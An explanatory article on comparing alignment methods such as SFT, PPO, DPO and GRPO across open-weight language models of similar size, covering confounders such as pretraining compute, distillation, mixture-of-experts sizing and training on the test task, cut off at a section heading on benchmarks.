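# Comparing alignment methods across open-weight language models of matched size

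## What is compared when two aligned chat models are set side by side?

An aligned chat model is a language model that its developer has trained to respond to people usefully, truthfully, and without helping anyone do serious harm. Developers use several procedures for this training, called alignment methods, and disagree about which works best. A common way to compare methods is to run two chat models of about the same size on the same tests and attribute the better result to that model's alignment method.

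Size here means the number of parameters, the numbers inside a neural network that training adjusts. A model with "8B" in its name has about eight billion of them. A model is open-weight if its developer lets anyone download its parameters, also called weights, even if the training data and code are not public. Open-weight models suit this kind of comparison because outsiders can run them on their own machines under identical settings and train them further.

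### How a base model becomes a chat model

Training starts with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across an enormous body of text. The result is a base model, which continues the text it is given and may not answer a question. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook by Lambert (2025), gives the example of the prompt "What is the capital of France?" A base model may well continue with the same question about Germany and then Italy, since lists of questions are common in its training text. A chat model replies that the capital is Paris.

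Post-training is everything done to turn a base model into a chat model. The classic sequence comes from InstructGPT, a 2022 OpenAI model whose methods OpenAI reused for ChatGPT. OpenAI first trained a base model to imitate about 10,000 example answers. It then collected human judgements of which answers were better for about 33,000 prompts, and trained a second model to predict those judgements. Finally, it used reinforcement learning on 31,000 prompts to train the first model to give answers that the second model scored highly.

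Few developers now stop there. Tülu 3, an open recipe that Lambert and others at the Allen Institute for AI published in late 2024, used about a million example answers, then about a million preference judgements, then a short round of reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. The developers of DeepSeek R1, a Chinese reasoning model, ran large-scale reinforcement learning early, went back to imitation on roughly 800,000 samples, and finished with more reinforcement learning. Several developers in 2026 train a set of specialist models (nine for Kimi K3, more than ten for DeepSeek V4) and then train one final model to match them all. Calling a current model "a DPO model" or "an RLHF model" therefore usually describes only one of its several training stages.

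### The main alignment methods

In the formulas below, $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is the answer, and $\theta$ stands for all the model's parameters. The model gives each possible answer a probability $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$. Because the model writes one token at a time, this is the product of the probabilities of the answer's tokens, each given the prompt and the tokens before it. The letter $\pi$ stands for "policy", the reinforcement learning term for the model.

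**Supervised fine-tuning (SFT)** takes in prompts paired with example answers, which people or a stronger model have written. Training lowers this loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big]$$

Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of examples, $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over it, and $\log$ is the natural logarithm. The loss falls as the model gives the example answers more probability. This is the same next-token loss as in pretraining, except that developers normally count only the tokens of the answer, not the prompt. The resulting model answers in the right format and roughly the right manner. The weakness of SFT is that its examples contain only answers to copy, with none marked as worse than another.

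**Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF)** adds that information. Its raw material is the preference pair: two answers to one prompt, with a label for the one that a person preferred. Write the preferred answer as $y_w$ and the other as $y_l$ (for "win" and "lose"). Developers first fit a reward model $r_\phi(x,y)$, a network with its own parameters $\phi$ that outputs a single number for how good an answer is. As Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, set out the standard procedure, the fit assumes that a person prefers $y_w$ with probability

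$$\sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

This is the Bradley–Terry model, an old statistical model of paired contests. Under it, a lead of one point in reward means a 73% chance of being preferred. The developers then freeze the reward model and train the chat model to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\; y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathbb{D}_{\text{KL}}\big[\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big]$$

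In this expression, $\mathcal{D}$ is a set of prompts, and $y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)$ means that the model in training generates the answers, so the left-hand term is the average reward of those answers. The reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the starting point, normally the SFT model. The KL divergence $\mathbb{D}_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far the new model has moved from that copy. It is the average of $\log\big(\pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$ over the new model's answers, and it is zero when both models assign the same probability to every answer. The positive number $\beta$ sets how strongly the objective penalizes this divergence.

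The penalty matters because the reward model only approximates human judgement, and is accurate only for answers similar to those it learned from. Without the penalty, the model being trained can drift into strange text that happens to score well, or collapse onto a single high-scoring answer.

Proximal policy optimization (PPO) was the first widely used algorithm for this maximisation. At each step, the chat model writes a batch of answers and the reward model scores them. Another network, the value model, estimates the expected score at each token. PPO raises the probability of tokens whose result beats the estimate and lowers it for those that fall short. Once a token's probability has moved by more than a set fraction in the intended direction, a clipping rule stops pushing it further, which keeps each update small. PPO needs four networks (the chat, reward, value and reference models),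 whereas SFT needs one.

**Direct preference optimization (DPO)** uses the same preference pairs but does away with the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning. Rafailov and colleagues began from the RLHF objective above and noted that its best possible solution $\pi^*$ has a known form:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{1}{\beta}\,r(x,y)\Big)$$

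That is, take the reference model and multiply up the answers with high reward. The term $Z(x)$ rescales the result so that the probabilities add to one. Computing it would mean summing over every possible answer, which nobody can do in practice. But the equation also works backwards, and expresses the reward in terms of the best model:

$$r(x,y) = \beta\,\Big(\log Z(x) + \log \pi^*(y\mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\Big)$$

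The Bradley–Terry model depends only on the difference between the rewards of two answers to the same prompt. The awkward $Z(x)$ is the same for both answers, so it cancels. Let $s_\theta(x,y)$ stand for the log-probability that the new model gives an answer, minus the log-probability that the reference model gives it. Putting what remains into the loss for fitting a reward model then gives, for a single preference pair,

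$$-\log\sigma\big(\beta\, s_\theta(x,y_w) - \beta\, s_\theta(x,y_l)\big)$$

and the DPO loss is the average of this quantity over all the preference pairs. The other symbols keep their meanings. The value of $s_\theta$ is positive for an answer that training has made more probable, and negative for one that it has made less probable.

At the start of training the two models are identical, so both values of $s_\theta$ are zero and the loss is $\log 2$, about 0.69. Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1, and training raises the log-probability of the preferred answer by 2 and lowers that of the rejected answer by 3. The bracket after $\sigma$ becomes 0.5 and the loss drops to about 0.47. If instead the preferred answer's log-probability falls by 1 and the rejected answer's falls by 6, the loss is the same. The DPO loss depends only on the gap between the two changes, and Lambert notes that in practice both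 probabilities often go down, with the rejected answer's going down further. Where the lost probability ends up is not well understood.

In theory, PPO and DPO have the same optimum. However, PPO trains on answers that the model has just written, while standard DPO trains on a fixed set of answers, some or all of which other models may have written.

DPO has dozens of variants, and four appear very often in comparisons. IPO replaces the logistic loss with a squared one, so that training aims for a fixed gap between the two answers instead of continually widening it. KTO does not need pairs. *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes it as training on binary feedback, which marks a single answer as good or bad. SimPO drops the reference model, compares the average log-probability per token, and requires a minimum margin between the two answers. ORPO also drops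 the reference model, and it combines SFT and preference training in one stage by adding a term to the SFT loss that compares the odds of the two answers.

**Group relative policy optimization (GRPO)** belongs with PPO rather than DPO. It takes in prompts and some way of scoring answers. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), the paper that introduced it, removed PPO's value model, which is usually about as large as the chat model itself. In its place, the chat model writes a group of $G$ answers to each prompt, and each answer's score counts relative to the group:

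$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward of answer $i$, "std" is the standard deviation of the group's rewards, and $A_i$ is the answer's advantage. If four answers earn rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0, the first has an advantage of about 1.7 and the others about −0.6 each. Training then raises or lowers the probability of every token in an answer according to the answer's advantage, with the same clipping as in PPO. The rewards may come from a learned reward model, in which case GRPO is a form of RLHF. They may also come from a program that checks a mathematical answer, as in *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026). Training with such a program uses no human preferences, and calling the result "alignment" in the sense of intended conduct is a stretch, though comparison tables often list it alongside the other methods.

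**Constitutional AI** is Anthropic's name for training on AI feedback under written principles. The developers start with a set of prompts and a short list of rules. The model answers a prompt, criticises its answer against one of the rules, and rewrites it. The developers use the rewritten answers for SFT. Then a feedback model reads a prompt, two answers and a rule, and picks the answer that better fits the rule. Those choices become preference pairs for RLHF. *Constitutional AI* (2022) reports training a relatively harmless and non-evasive assistant this way with no human labels for harmfulness. The method changes the source of the data but keeps the same losses. Asking whether constitutional AI beats PPO therefore makes little sense, because one model can be trained with both, and DPO could train on the same AI-labelled pairs.

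### Method and recipe

A method, as the term has been used so far, is a procedure. Running it requires choosing a starting model, a dataset, a learning rate, a value of $\beta$, and its place in the order of stages. The method and these choices together make up a recipe, so each aligned model is the result of a recipe rather than of a method alone.

The same method name can cover quite different training setups. *DeepSeekMath* ran GRPO with 64 answers per question and a KL coefficient of 0.04, while *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026) ran it with four answers per question and no KL penalty. A result from one setup is only weak evidence about the other.

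Lambert describes a case that shows how much the rest of the training recipe can matter. In 2024 the Allen Institute for AI released a small open model, OLMoE Instruct, and later a second version that kept most of the pretraining and updated the post-training. Its average score on popular benchmarks rose from 35 to 48, a large gain that came from the new recipe as a whole. In discussing the many algorithms related to DPO, Lambert says he thinks the starting model and the training data matter far more than the choice of algorithm. If that is right, a comparison of two finished models will mostly measure things other than the alignment method.

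### Two ways to run the comparison

In a hypothetical comparison, one company releases Heron-8B, trained with SFT and then PPO, and another releases Plover-8B, trained with SFT and then DPO. Both are open-weight models with eight billion parameters. On a test of harmful requests, Heron declines 94% and Plover declines 88%.

A researcher who downloads the two models and obtains those figures has made a released-model comparison. This requires no training and tests the models people actually use, so it gives someone choosing between them the information they need. But the companies also started from different base models, used different data, and differed in many other ways. Any such difference that could account for the six-point gap is a confounder.

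In a controlled comparison, the researcher would run SFT once on a single 8B base model and make two copies of the result. The researcher would then train one copy with PPO and the other with DPO, using the same prompts and preference pairs, and evaluate both on the same test. If the PPO copy does better, the difference can't be due to the base model or the preference data.

In *More RLHF, More Trust?*, Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2024) compared PPO and DPO. They started with four base models, three from the Pythia research family (1.4, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters) and a 7B Llama from Meta, and gave each one SFT on about 100,000 conversations. They then trained separate copies of each SFT model with PPO and DPO, and tested the resulting models for toxicity, bias, privacy leaks and other faults.

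Even this design does not isolate the method perfectly. Unlike DPO, PPO needs a reward model, so Li and colleagues used a publicly available 6B model already fine-tuned on the same comparisons. It ranked 69% of unseen pairs correctly. A better reward model might have changed the PPO results, and whether to count the reward model as part of PPO or as part of the recipe is a matter of taste. Each method also needs its own tuning for the comparison to be fair.

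Another limitation of controlled comparisons is that they are usually simpler than real post-training. In *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2026) used only fixed preference pairs and left out methods that train on newly generated answers, so that differences between losses would be easier to see. This is good experimental practice, but it means that the winner is the best loss for a two-stage pipeline, while a commercial model may go through many more stages.

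### Why researchers match on size

Hardware is part of the reason to compare models of similar size. At the usual precision of two bytes per parameter, an 8B model takes up 16 gigabytes, which fits on a single good graphics card. Someone with one such card is choosing among models of about that size, so knowing that a model fifty times larger does better is of little use to them.

Training takes far more memory than running a model, because the computer must also store a gradient and running statistics for each parameter it updates. PPO also needs memory for its extra networks. Using 80-gigabyte cards, Li (2026) trained all the parameters of models up to 3B but found this infeasible at 7B. For the 7B models, Li used LoRA, which needs less memory because it freezes the model and trains a small set of added parameters. Comparing models of the same size keeps the computing requirements roughly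 equal, and at 8B or less a university group can usually meet them, which helps explain why so much of the controlled evidence comes from small models.

Size also has a large effect on scores. Li measured Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, before applying any of the methods under study. The 1.5B model solved 31% and the 7B model 76%. The best method in the study raised the 1.5B model to 58%, still well below the 7B model's starting score. Comparing a small model trained with a good method against a large one trained with a poor method would therefore show the effect of size rather than the quality of the methods.

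The relation is not perfectly regular. Li's 3B model scored only 11% because it gave so many answers in the wrong format; a more lenient reading of the same answers gives 63%. The argument for matching on size is also stronger for capability than for safety. Li and colleagues (2024) cite earlier research suggesting that larger models are not inherently more trustworthy on several of the faults they measured. Matching on size is still sensible for a safety test, but it may remove less unwanted variation than it does in mathematics. In either case, two 8B models can still differ in nearly everything except size.

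### From a score to a claim about a method

Readers of such comparisons usually want to draw a conclusion from the score. The possible conclusions about Heron and Plover, listed below, range from nearly trivial to very ambitious.

1. *Heron scored higher than Plover on this test.* For this to be true, the researcher need only have given both models the same prompts and graded them in the same way.
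2. *Heron declines harmful requests more reliably than Plover.* This is about behaviour beyond the test. It requires that the six points are not luck, and that the result would survive other requests and other wordings.
3. *Heron's post-training is better at producing this behaviour.* Now the claim is about a recipe, and the base models have to be ruled out as the explanation. Perhaps Heron's base model saw less harmful text in pretraining.
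4. *PPO produced the advantage.* This singles out the method from everything else in the recipe: the data, the settings and the order of stages.
5. *PPO produces this advantage over DPO generally.* The claim now extends to base models, datasets and sizes that nobody in the comparison tried.
6. *PPO aligns models better than DPO.* This requires, on top of the rest, that the tests measure what the developer actually intended. A model that declined every request, harmless ones included, would score 100% on the test that Heron won.

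The two designs cover different parts of this list. Testing Heron and Plover more thoroughly can establish that one behaves better without revealing why. A controlled experiment on an 8B base model can show that PPO caused the difference there, but not whether Heron is safer than Plover.

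## What does an equal parameter count hold constant?

Two models with the same number of parameters take up the same memory if they store each parameter at the same precision. They also need roughly the same computation per token. In a dense model, which uses all its parameters on every token, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition. *Inference economics of language models* (2025) gives the total as $2N$ operations per token for a model with $N$ parameters, or about 16 billion for an 8B model.

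Equal size guarantees very little else. Meta's Llama 2-Chat 7B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct are an example. *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin et al., 2023) describes post-training by SFT, then rejection sampling (generating several answers to a prompt and training on the best) and PPO. For Llama 3.1, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes SFT, rejection sampling and DPO. Comparing the two models is a poor test of PPO against DPO because, although they come from one company and differ by only a billion parameters, almost everything else about them differs too.

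### Pretraining compute and data

The computation that goes into pretraining depends on the amount of text as well as on the size of the model. A standard approximation for dense models is

$$C \approx 6ND$$

where $C$ is the number of operations, $N$ the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training tokens. For each parameter and token, two operations go into making the prediction and about four into working out how to adjust the parameter. Meta's papers give 2 trillion tokens for Llama 2 7B and about 15 trillion for Llama 3.1 8B, so

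$$C_{\text{Llama 2}} \approx 6 \times (7\times10^{9}) \times (2\times10^{12}) = 8.4\times10^{22}$$

$$C_{\text{Llama 3.1}} \approx 6 \times (8\times10^{9}) \times (15\times10^{12}) = 7.2\times10^{23}$$

Llama 3.1 8B received about 8.6 times as much computation. Its extra billion parameters account for a factor of only 1.14, and the additional text accounts for the rest. (The Llama 3 paper puts Llama 2's corpus at 1.8 trillion tokens, where Llama 2's own paper has 2 trillion. On the lower figure the ratio would be 9.5.)

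Other pairs of similar size are further apart. The table applies the same formula to five base models. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2024) gives the token counts for Pythia, Gemma and Qwen2.

| Base model | Parameters | Training tokens | Operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 6.9B | 6.9 billion | 0.3 trillion | 1.2 × 10²² |
| Llama 2 7B | 7 billion | 2 trillion | 8.4 × 10²² |
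| Gemma 7B | 7 billion | 6 trillion | 2.5 × 10²³ |
| Qwen2 7B | 7 billion | 7 trillion | 2.9 × 10²³ |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8 billion | 15 trillion | 7.2 × 10²³ |

These differences show up in benchmark scores even before alignment. Touvron and colleagues tested several 7B base models on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test on which guessing earns 25%. Falcon scored 26.2, MPT 26.8, the original Llama 35.1 and Llama 2 45.3. The number of training tokens can't be the whole explanation, since Falcon 7B trained on 1.5 trillion and the original Llama 7B on only 1 trillion. The content of the text also matters. On programming tests, MPT led with 20.5, ahead of Llama 2 with 16.8 and Falcon with 5.6.

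A small amount of well-chosen text can raise a model's benchmark scores. In an experiment, Meta added the training sets of two mathematics benchmarks, GSM8K and MATH, near the end of pretraining. The 8B model improved by 24.0% on GSM8K and 6.4% on MATH, while the 405B model hardly changed. Meta left such training sets out of this phase for the models it released. A competitor could include them, and would gain most at the smaller sizes that researchers tend to compare.

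Pretraining can also change how well an alignment method works. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025) applied the same instruction tuning to successive checkpoints of three models, two of them with 7B parameters, and found that overtrained checkpoints were harder to fine-tune. If that holds generally, Llama 3.1 8B may be both the more capable base model and the harder one to align. Subtracting each base model's score from its chat model's score would then not isolate the effect of the alignment method either.

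### Distillation, post-training data and release date

A developer can also give a small model some of a large model's abilities through distillation, which means training the small model (the student) to reproduce the outputs of the large one (the teacher). *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (2026) explains that Alibaba's Qwen3 models from 0.6B to 14B, including Qwen3-8B, got their two modes of answering, with and without written reasoning, from the flagship models. They first imitated the flagships by SFT, then went through on-policy distillation, in which the student writes the answers and learns to match the probabilities that the teacher gives to each token.

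*Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) reports that on-policy distillation raised one benchmark score from 55.0 to 74.4 and another from 42.8 to 65.5 for an 8B checkpoint that had already been trained to imitate a teacher's answers. The distillation took 1,800 GPU hours. The behaviour of Qwen3-8B is therefore partly due to the much larger models that taught it, and can't be credited to an alignment method alone. The same is true to some degree of Llama 3.1 8B, since Meta used its 405B flagship to improve the smaller models during post-training. The formula for the 8B model omits the flagship's own pretraining, which took $3.8\times10^{25}$ operations, about 53 times the figure calculated above for the 8B model.

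Even with the developer and the size fixed, new post-training can change a model a great deal. *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) gives scores for the original Qwen3-4B and for an update of the same size, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, along with the original Qwen3-8B:

| Benchmark | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | 58.0 | 69.6 | 63.4 |
| GPQA (advanced science) | 41.7 | 62.0 | 39.3 |
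| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 19.1 | 47.4 | 20.9 |
| Arena-Hard v2 (win rate in open-ended chat) | 9.5 | 43.4 | 15.5 |

The updated 4B model beats the original 8B model on all four benchmarks, so a few months of work on the training recipe made more difference than doubling the model's size. The score on Arena-Hard, which Qwen's table lists under "Alignment", rose from 9.5 to 43.4. A reader who knew only the model sizes and the names of the training methods could not have predicted that rise.

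Release date is therefore a confounder, because models released at different times differ in many aspects of data and technique that developers often don't publish, and in what their developers were trying to achieve. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues point out that developers of chat models in early and mid 2023 mostly aimed for answers that people preferred in conversation, and that the Llama 2 paper contains no benchmark evaluations of its chat models. Later developers trained explicitly for benchmarks. Comparing PPO with DPO by giving Llama 2-Chat 7B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct the same mathematics test would thus penalize the older model for lacking something its developers weren't aiming for.

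### Differences introduced by the tester

The confounders so far arise in training. Three more depend on how the tester runs the models, and these the tester can control.

Models with the same parameter count can still need different chat templates, the fixed formatting that marks where the user's message ends and the model's answer should begin. According to *A Comparative Study of Task Adaptation Techniques of Large Language Models* (2025), the Llama 2 chat models need tags around the instruction and the system prompt (standing instructions placed before the conversation), markers for the start and end of the text, and particular spacing and line breaks. A tester who sends such a model plain text, or uses another model's template, is testing it in conditions it wasn't trained for. In Qwen3, the template also turns reasoning on or off. When the tester turns it off, the template inserts an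 empty reasoning block at the start of the answer, and the model has learned to reply directly after one. System prompts can also affect the comparison. If one model's system prompt includes an instruction to be cautious and the other model has no system prompt, a difference in refusals may come from the prompt.

Models with the same parameter count can also differ in numerical precision. At two bytes per parameter, Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B, an 80-billion-parameter model from Alibaba, takes up 160 gigabytes. Qwen also publishes an 8-bit version, which halves that. LM Studio's *Qwen3 Next*, a download page for people who run models on their own computers, lists a minimum of 42 gigabytes, or about four bits per parameter. All of these go by the same model name and parameter count. Rounding the parameters changes the model's calculations, so a fair test requires either using the same precision for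 both models or measuring how rounding affects each.

The length of the reasoning probably matters most of the three for current models. Two models that use the same computation per token can use very different amounts per answer. An 8B model that replies in 500 tokens performs about $8\times10^{12}$ operations. If it first writes out its reasoning and uses 20,000 tokens, it performs $3.2\times10^{14}$, 40 times as many. The extra computation raises scores. In the Qwen3 report, the largest model's scores on four benchmarks in mathematics, coding and science rise smoothly with the number of reasoning tokens allowed.

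Changing the token limit can also reverse a ranking. *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models* (2026) trained a copy of Qwen3-8B to match the answers that Qwen3-8B gives when told to be concise. The copy did better than the original under short token limits and worse under long ones. Someone who tested both models at only one limit would have ranked them without seeing that the order depended on it.

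### Mixture-of-experts models

The "size" of a mixture-of-experts model can mean either its total parameter count or the number of parameters active for each token. Many of the model's layers contain a large number of separate subnetworks, called experts, and a small router picks a few of them for each token. Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B, released in September 2025, has 80 billion parameters, of which about 3 billion are active for each token (hence "A3B"). Qwen states that the model has 512 experts and activates 10 of them, plus one shared expert.

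*What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning after pretraining, notes that computation scales with the active parameters but memory scales with the total, because every expert has to be loaded in case the router picks it. Qwen3-Next could therefore reasonably be matched with any of several models. The formula above, with 3 billion active parameters and Qwen's figure of 15 trillion tokens, puts its training compute at about $2.7\times10^{23}$ operations.

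| Quantity matched | A dense opponent | What remains unequal |
|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | Llama 3.1 70B, roughly | The opponent does about 23 times the computation per token, and had about 23 times the training compute |
| Active parameters | Any 3B model | Qwen3-Next needs about 27 times the memory |
| Training compute | Qwen2 7B | Qwen3-Next needs about 11 times the memory, but less than half the computation per token |
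| Inference cost | Depends on how many people use the model at once | Memory and training compute |

The last row needs some explanation. Besides doing arithmetic, a computer has to read the parameters from memory at each step, and that can take longer than the arithmetic. *Inference economics of language models* estimates how many experts the computer reads when it processes $b$ conversations together. For Qwen3-Next the estimate is

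$$512 \times \left(1 - \left(1 - \tfrac{10}{512}\right)^{b}\right)$$

Qwen3-Next reads 10 experts per layer at each step when serving one conversation, and about 441 when serving 100, because different conversations use different experts. For one person at home, it runs at something like the speed of a small model, if it fits in memory. On a busy server, it reads nearly as many weights per step as an 80B model without experts, but all the conversations share that reading and the arithmetic per token stays low.

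The result of a comparison can depend on whether the researcher matches total or active parameters. Wael (2026), in *Dense vs Sparse Pretraining at Tiny Scale*, trained three small models on the same children's stories. The mixture-of-experts model had 21.06 million parameters, 14.77 million of them active. One dense model matched its active parameters and the other its total. Averaged over three seeds, the prediction loss (lower is better) was 1.655 for the small dense model, 1.579 for the mixture of experts and 1.561 for the large dense model. The mixture of experts therefore did better than the dense model with the same number of active parameters, but worse than the one with the same total. *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* (2026) found the same reversal with about 85 million parameters. All of these models are at least 80 times smaller than a 7B chat model, and the gaps may not be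 the same size in larger models.

The reversal may not carry over either. *Mixture-of-Experts Can Surpass Dense LLMs Under Strictly Equal Resource* (2025) reports the result in its title with both total parameters and training compute matched. But a mixture of experts does less computation per token, so it had to train on more tokens than the dense model to use the same compute.

Matching Qwen3-Next with 3B models seems the worst choice for comparing capability. Qwen reports that the Qwen3-Next base model outperforms the dense Qwen3-32B base model at a tenth of the training cost. Someone choosing a model to run should match on whichever resource is scarce, usually memory at home and computation on a large server. Someone studying an alignment method gains little from any of the four choices, because each still leaves two different base models. The architecture can also interfere with the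 method. *What Broke & Why* warns that mixtures of experts break standard GRPO and are prone to routing collapse, in which the router sends nearly everything to a few experts. A poor GRPO result on such a model might come from a router problem and reveal little about GRPO on a dense model.

### Training on the test task

Even when two models match in size, training compute and every inference setting, one may have been trained much more on the kind of question in the test. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues call this training on the test task and distinguish it from contamination, in which the benchmark's own questions end up in the training data.

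Contamination is hard to rule out. *BAITBENCH* (2026) notes in its review of earlier work that text matching misses paraphrased questions, and that benchmark material can also leak into training data through datasets derived from the benchmark. Careful developers therefore look for more than exact matches. For instance, *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) compared 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 test items by exact wording, near-duplication and meaning.

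A model can pass such a check and still have trained on the test task, which doesn't break any rules. Developers add question-and-answer data to pretraining, or choose the mix of text that gives the best benchmark scores. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes a direct way to do this: score documents by their similarity to benchmark examples, train a classifier to predict those scores for the whole corpus, and keep the top 10% of the text.

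To measure the effect, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues took 56 base models with between 70 million and 70 billion parameters and tested them on MMLU and GSM8K. They divided the models into those trained before and after November 2023, around the time that developers began to report such practices, and fitted this equation to the scores:

$$A = \alpha \max(0,\ \log C - c) + \theta\,\text{new} + r + \varepsilon$$

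$A$ is a model's accuracy, $C$ its pretraining compute and $r$ the accuracy of random guessing. The constant $c$ is the compute at which scores start to rise above guessing, $\alpha$ is how fast they rise after that, and $\varepsilon$ is noise. The variable "new" is 1 for the later models and 0 for the earlier ones, so $\theta$ is the newer models' lead at equal compute. This lead was about 7 percentage points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

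Next they trained every model on the same examples, about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks for MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics examples for GSM8K. Older models improved a great deal and newer ones only a little, so the newer models' lead shrank to almost nothing and was no longer statistically significant. On GSM8K, models moved an average of 7.7 places in the ranking of 56, and one moved 21.

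Two further experiments support the explanation. In the first, the researchers fine-tuned copies of older models on the practice data. The copies then led the originals by about as much as newer models had led older ones, and another round of practice for both groups removed that lead. In the second, the researchers changed the format of the questions. ARC and HellaSwag are usually scored by which answer text the model assigns the highest probability, and newer models had no advantage under that scoring. They had a large advantage when the same questions were presented as lettered multiple choice, as in MMLU. Scoring MMLU by answer text removed their advantage there. Practice with lettered options explains this pattern much better than memorized questions would.

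The result also holds for chat models. Among the 36 tested, newer models had a smaller lead over older ones than among base models, and the lead again disappeared after equal practice. Published rankings of released models generally don't equalize practice, so part of the advantage credited to better post-training may come from better preparation for the test.

The newer models' advantage on GSM8K may not have vanished entirely. In a follow-up causal analysis, the estimated remaining advantage was zero, but the standard error was 3.2 points, so the result is compatible with a true difference of six points in either direction. The correction also worked less well on harder benchmarks, reducing the newer models' lead by only 19% on MMLU-Pro and 33% on the hardest MATH problems. The researchers suspect a mismatch in the practice data, which mostly had four answer options, while MMLU-Pro has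 ten. When they cut MMLU-Pro to four options, the remaining lead shrank and was no longer significant.

### Using the correction to compare alignment methods

Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) later extended the approach in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, fine-tuning 61 models separately for each of 24 benchmarks. They measured the agreement between rankings with Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones. The average rose from 0.52 to 0.76, which means that the share of model pairs placed in the same order by two benchmarks rose from roughly 76% to roughly 88%.

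However, giving models identical practice before testing removes much of the effect of post-training, which is what a comparison of alignment methods is meant to measure. In a ranking that Zhang and colleagues plot, Google's Gemma 2 9B base model comes first and its instruction-tuned version 17th when tested as released. After identical practice, they come first and second. Most of the other base models also move close to their instruction-tuned versions. Zhang and colleagues say that testing after practice measures a model's potential after adaptation, and that direct testing remains the way to judge a model as released.

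The correction also needs suitable practice data. In *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, Wang and Heckel (2026) fine-tuned one 1.5B mathematics model on 1,000 examples from each of several datasets, and its accuracy on MATH500 varied by over 16% depending on the dataset. Their alternative needs only one example with a known answer. The model first trains on that example by reinforcement learning, then on the benchmark's questions without their answers, where it is rewarded for matching the majority of its own attempts. Before this training, fine-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B outscored their base model by an average of 27 points. Afterwards the lead almost disappeared, except for models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, which stayed ahead.

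Wang and Heckel conclude that many reported gains in reasoning come from familiarity with the task. They may well be right, but their treatment is itself GRPO, and several of the fine-tuned models had already been through reinforcement learning on mathematics. A base model would also catch up after a round of GRPO if GRPO were simply effective. The experiment still shows that the base model could reach those scores with very little outside information, which is a good reason to doubt that the longer recipes taught it much new mathematics.

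The difficulty is worse with safety tests. Giving every model equal practice makes sense for a mathematics benchmark, because the benchmark is meant to measure mathematical ability rather than familiarity with the format. For a test of harmful requests, the practice would consist of declining harmful requests. Once every model had trained on that, the test could no longer show which models had learned to decline from their original post-training.

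## Which capability benchmarks are used, and what do they reward?

Capability benchmarks measure how well a model does useful work, such as answering science questions, solving mathematics problems or drafting an email. Studies of alignment methods include them because developers also train models to be useful, and because training for good conduct can make a model worse at something it could do before. Researchers call this loss the alignment tax. If PPO and DPO left a model equally safe but PPO lowered its mathematics score by five points, most developers would pick DPO.

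What a benchmark can detect depends on how it turns an answer into a score, and the common benchmarks do this in four ways.

### Multiple choice

MMLU, the knowledge test from the previous section, scores a model by the share of multiple-choice questions it answers correctly. One question asks what happens when the US Federal Reserve buys bonds in the secondary market. The options are that the money supply increases, decreases or stays the same, or that the discount rate changes. The correct answer is that the money supply increases.

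Two harder tests work the same way. *MMLU-Pro* (2024) introduced a version of MMLU with ten options per question and more questions that need step-by-step reasoning. Guessing earns 10% on it. GPQA is smaller and harder still. According to *AI Benchmarks and Datasets for LLM Evaluation* (2024), experts in biology, physics and chemistry wrote its 448 questions, and highly skilled people from outside the field got 34% right.

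Multiple-choice scores depend mostly on pretraining, and ordinary chat training changes them little. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) gave an MMLU question about bonds to LLaMA-13B, a base model, and to Vicuna-13B, a chat model they had trained from it. Both answered correctly. When asked for three examples of how this affects daily life, LLaMA repeated itself about increasing the money supply, while Vicuna wrote a developed paragraph on each of three effects. Nearly any user would prefer Vicuna, but the MMLU question doesn't measure that difference.

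The harder tests are more sensitive to post-training: Qwen's updated 4B model, for instance, gained a lot on both.

### Exact answers and working code

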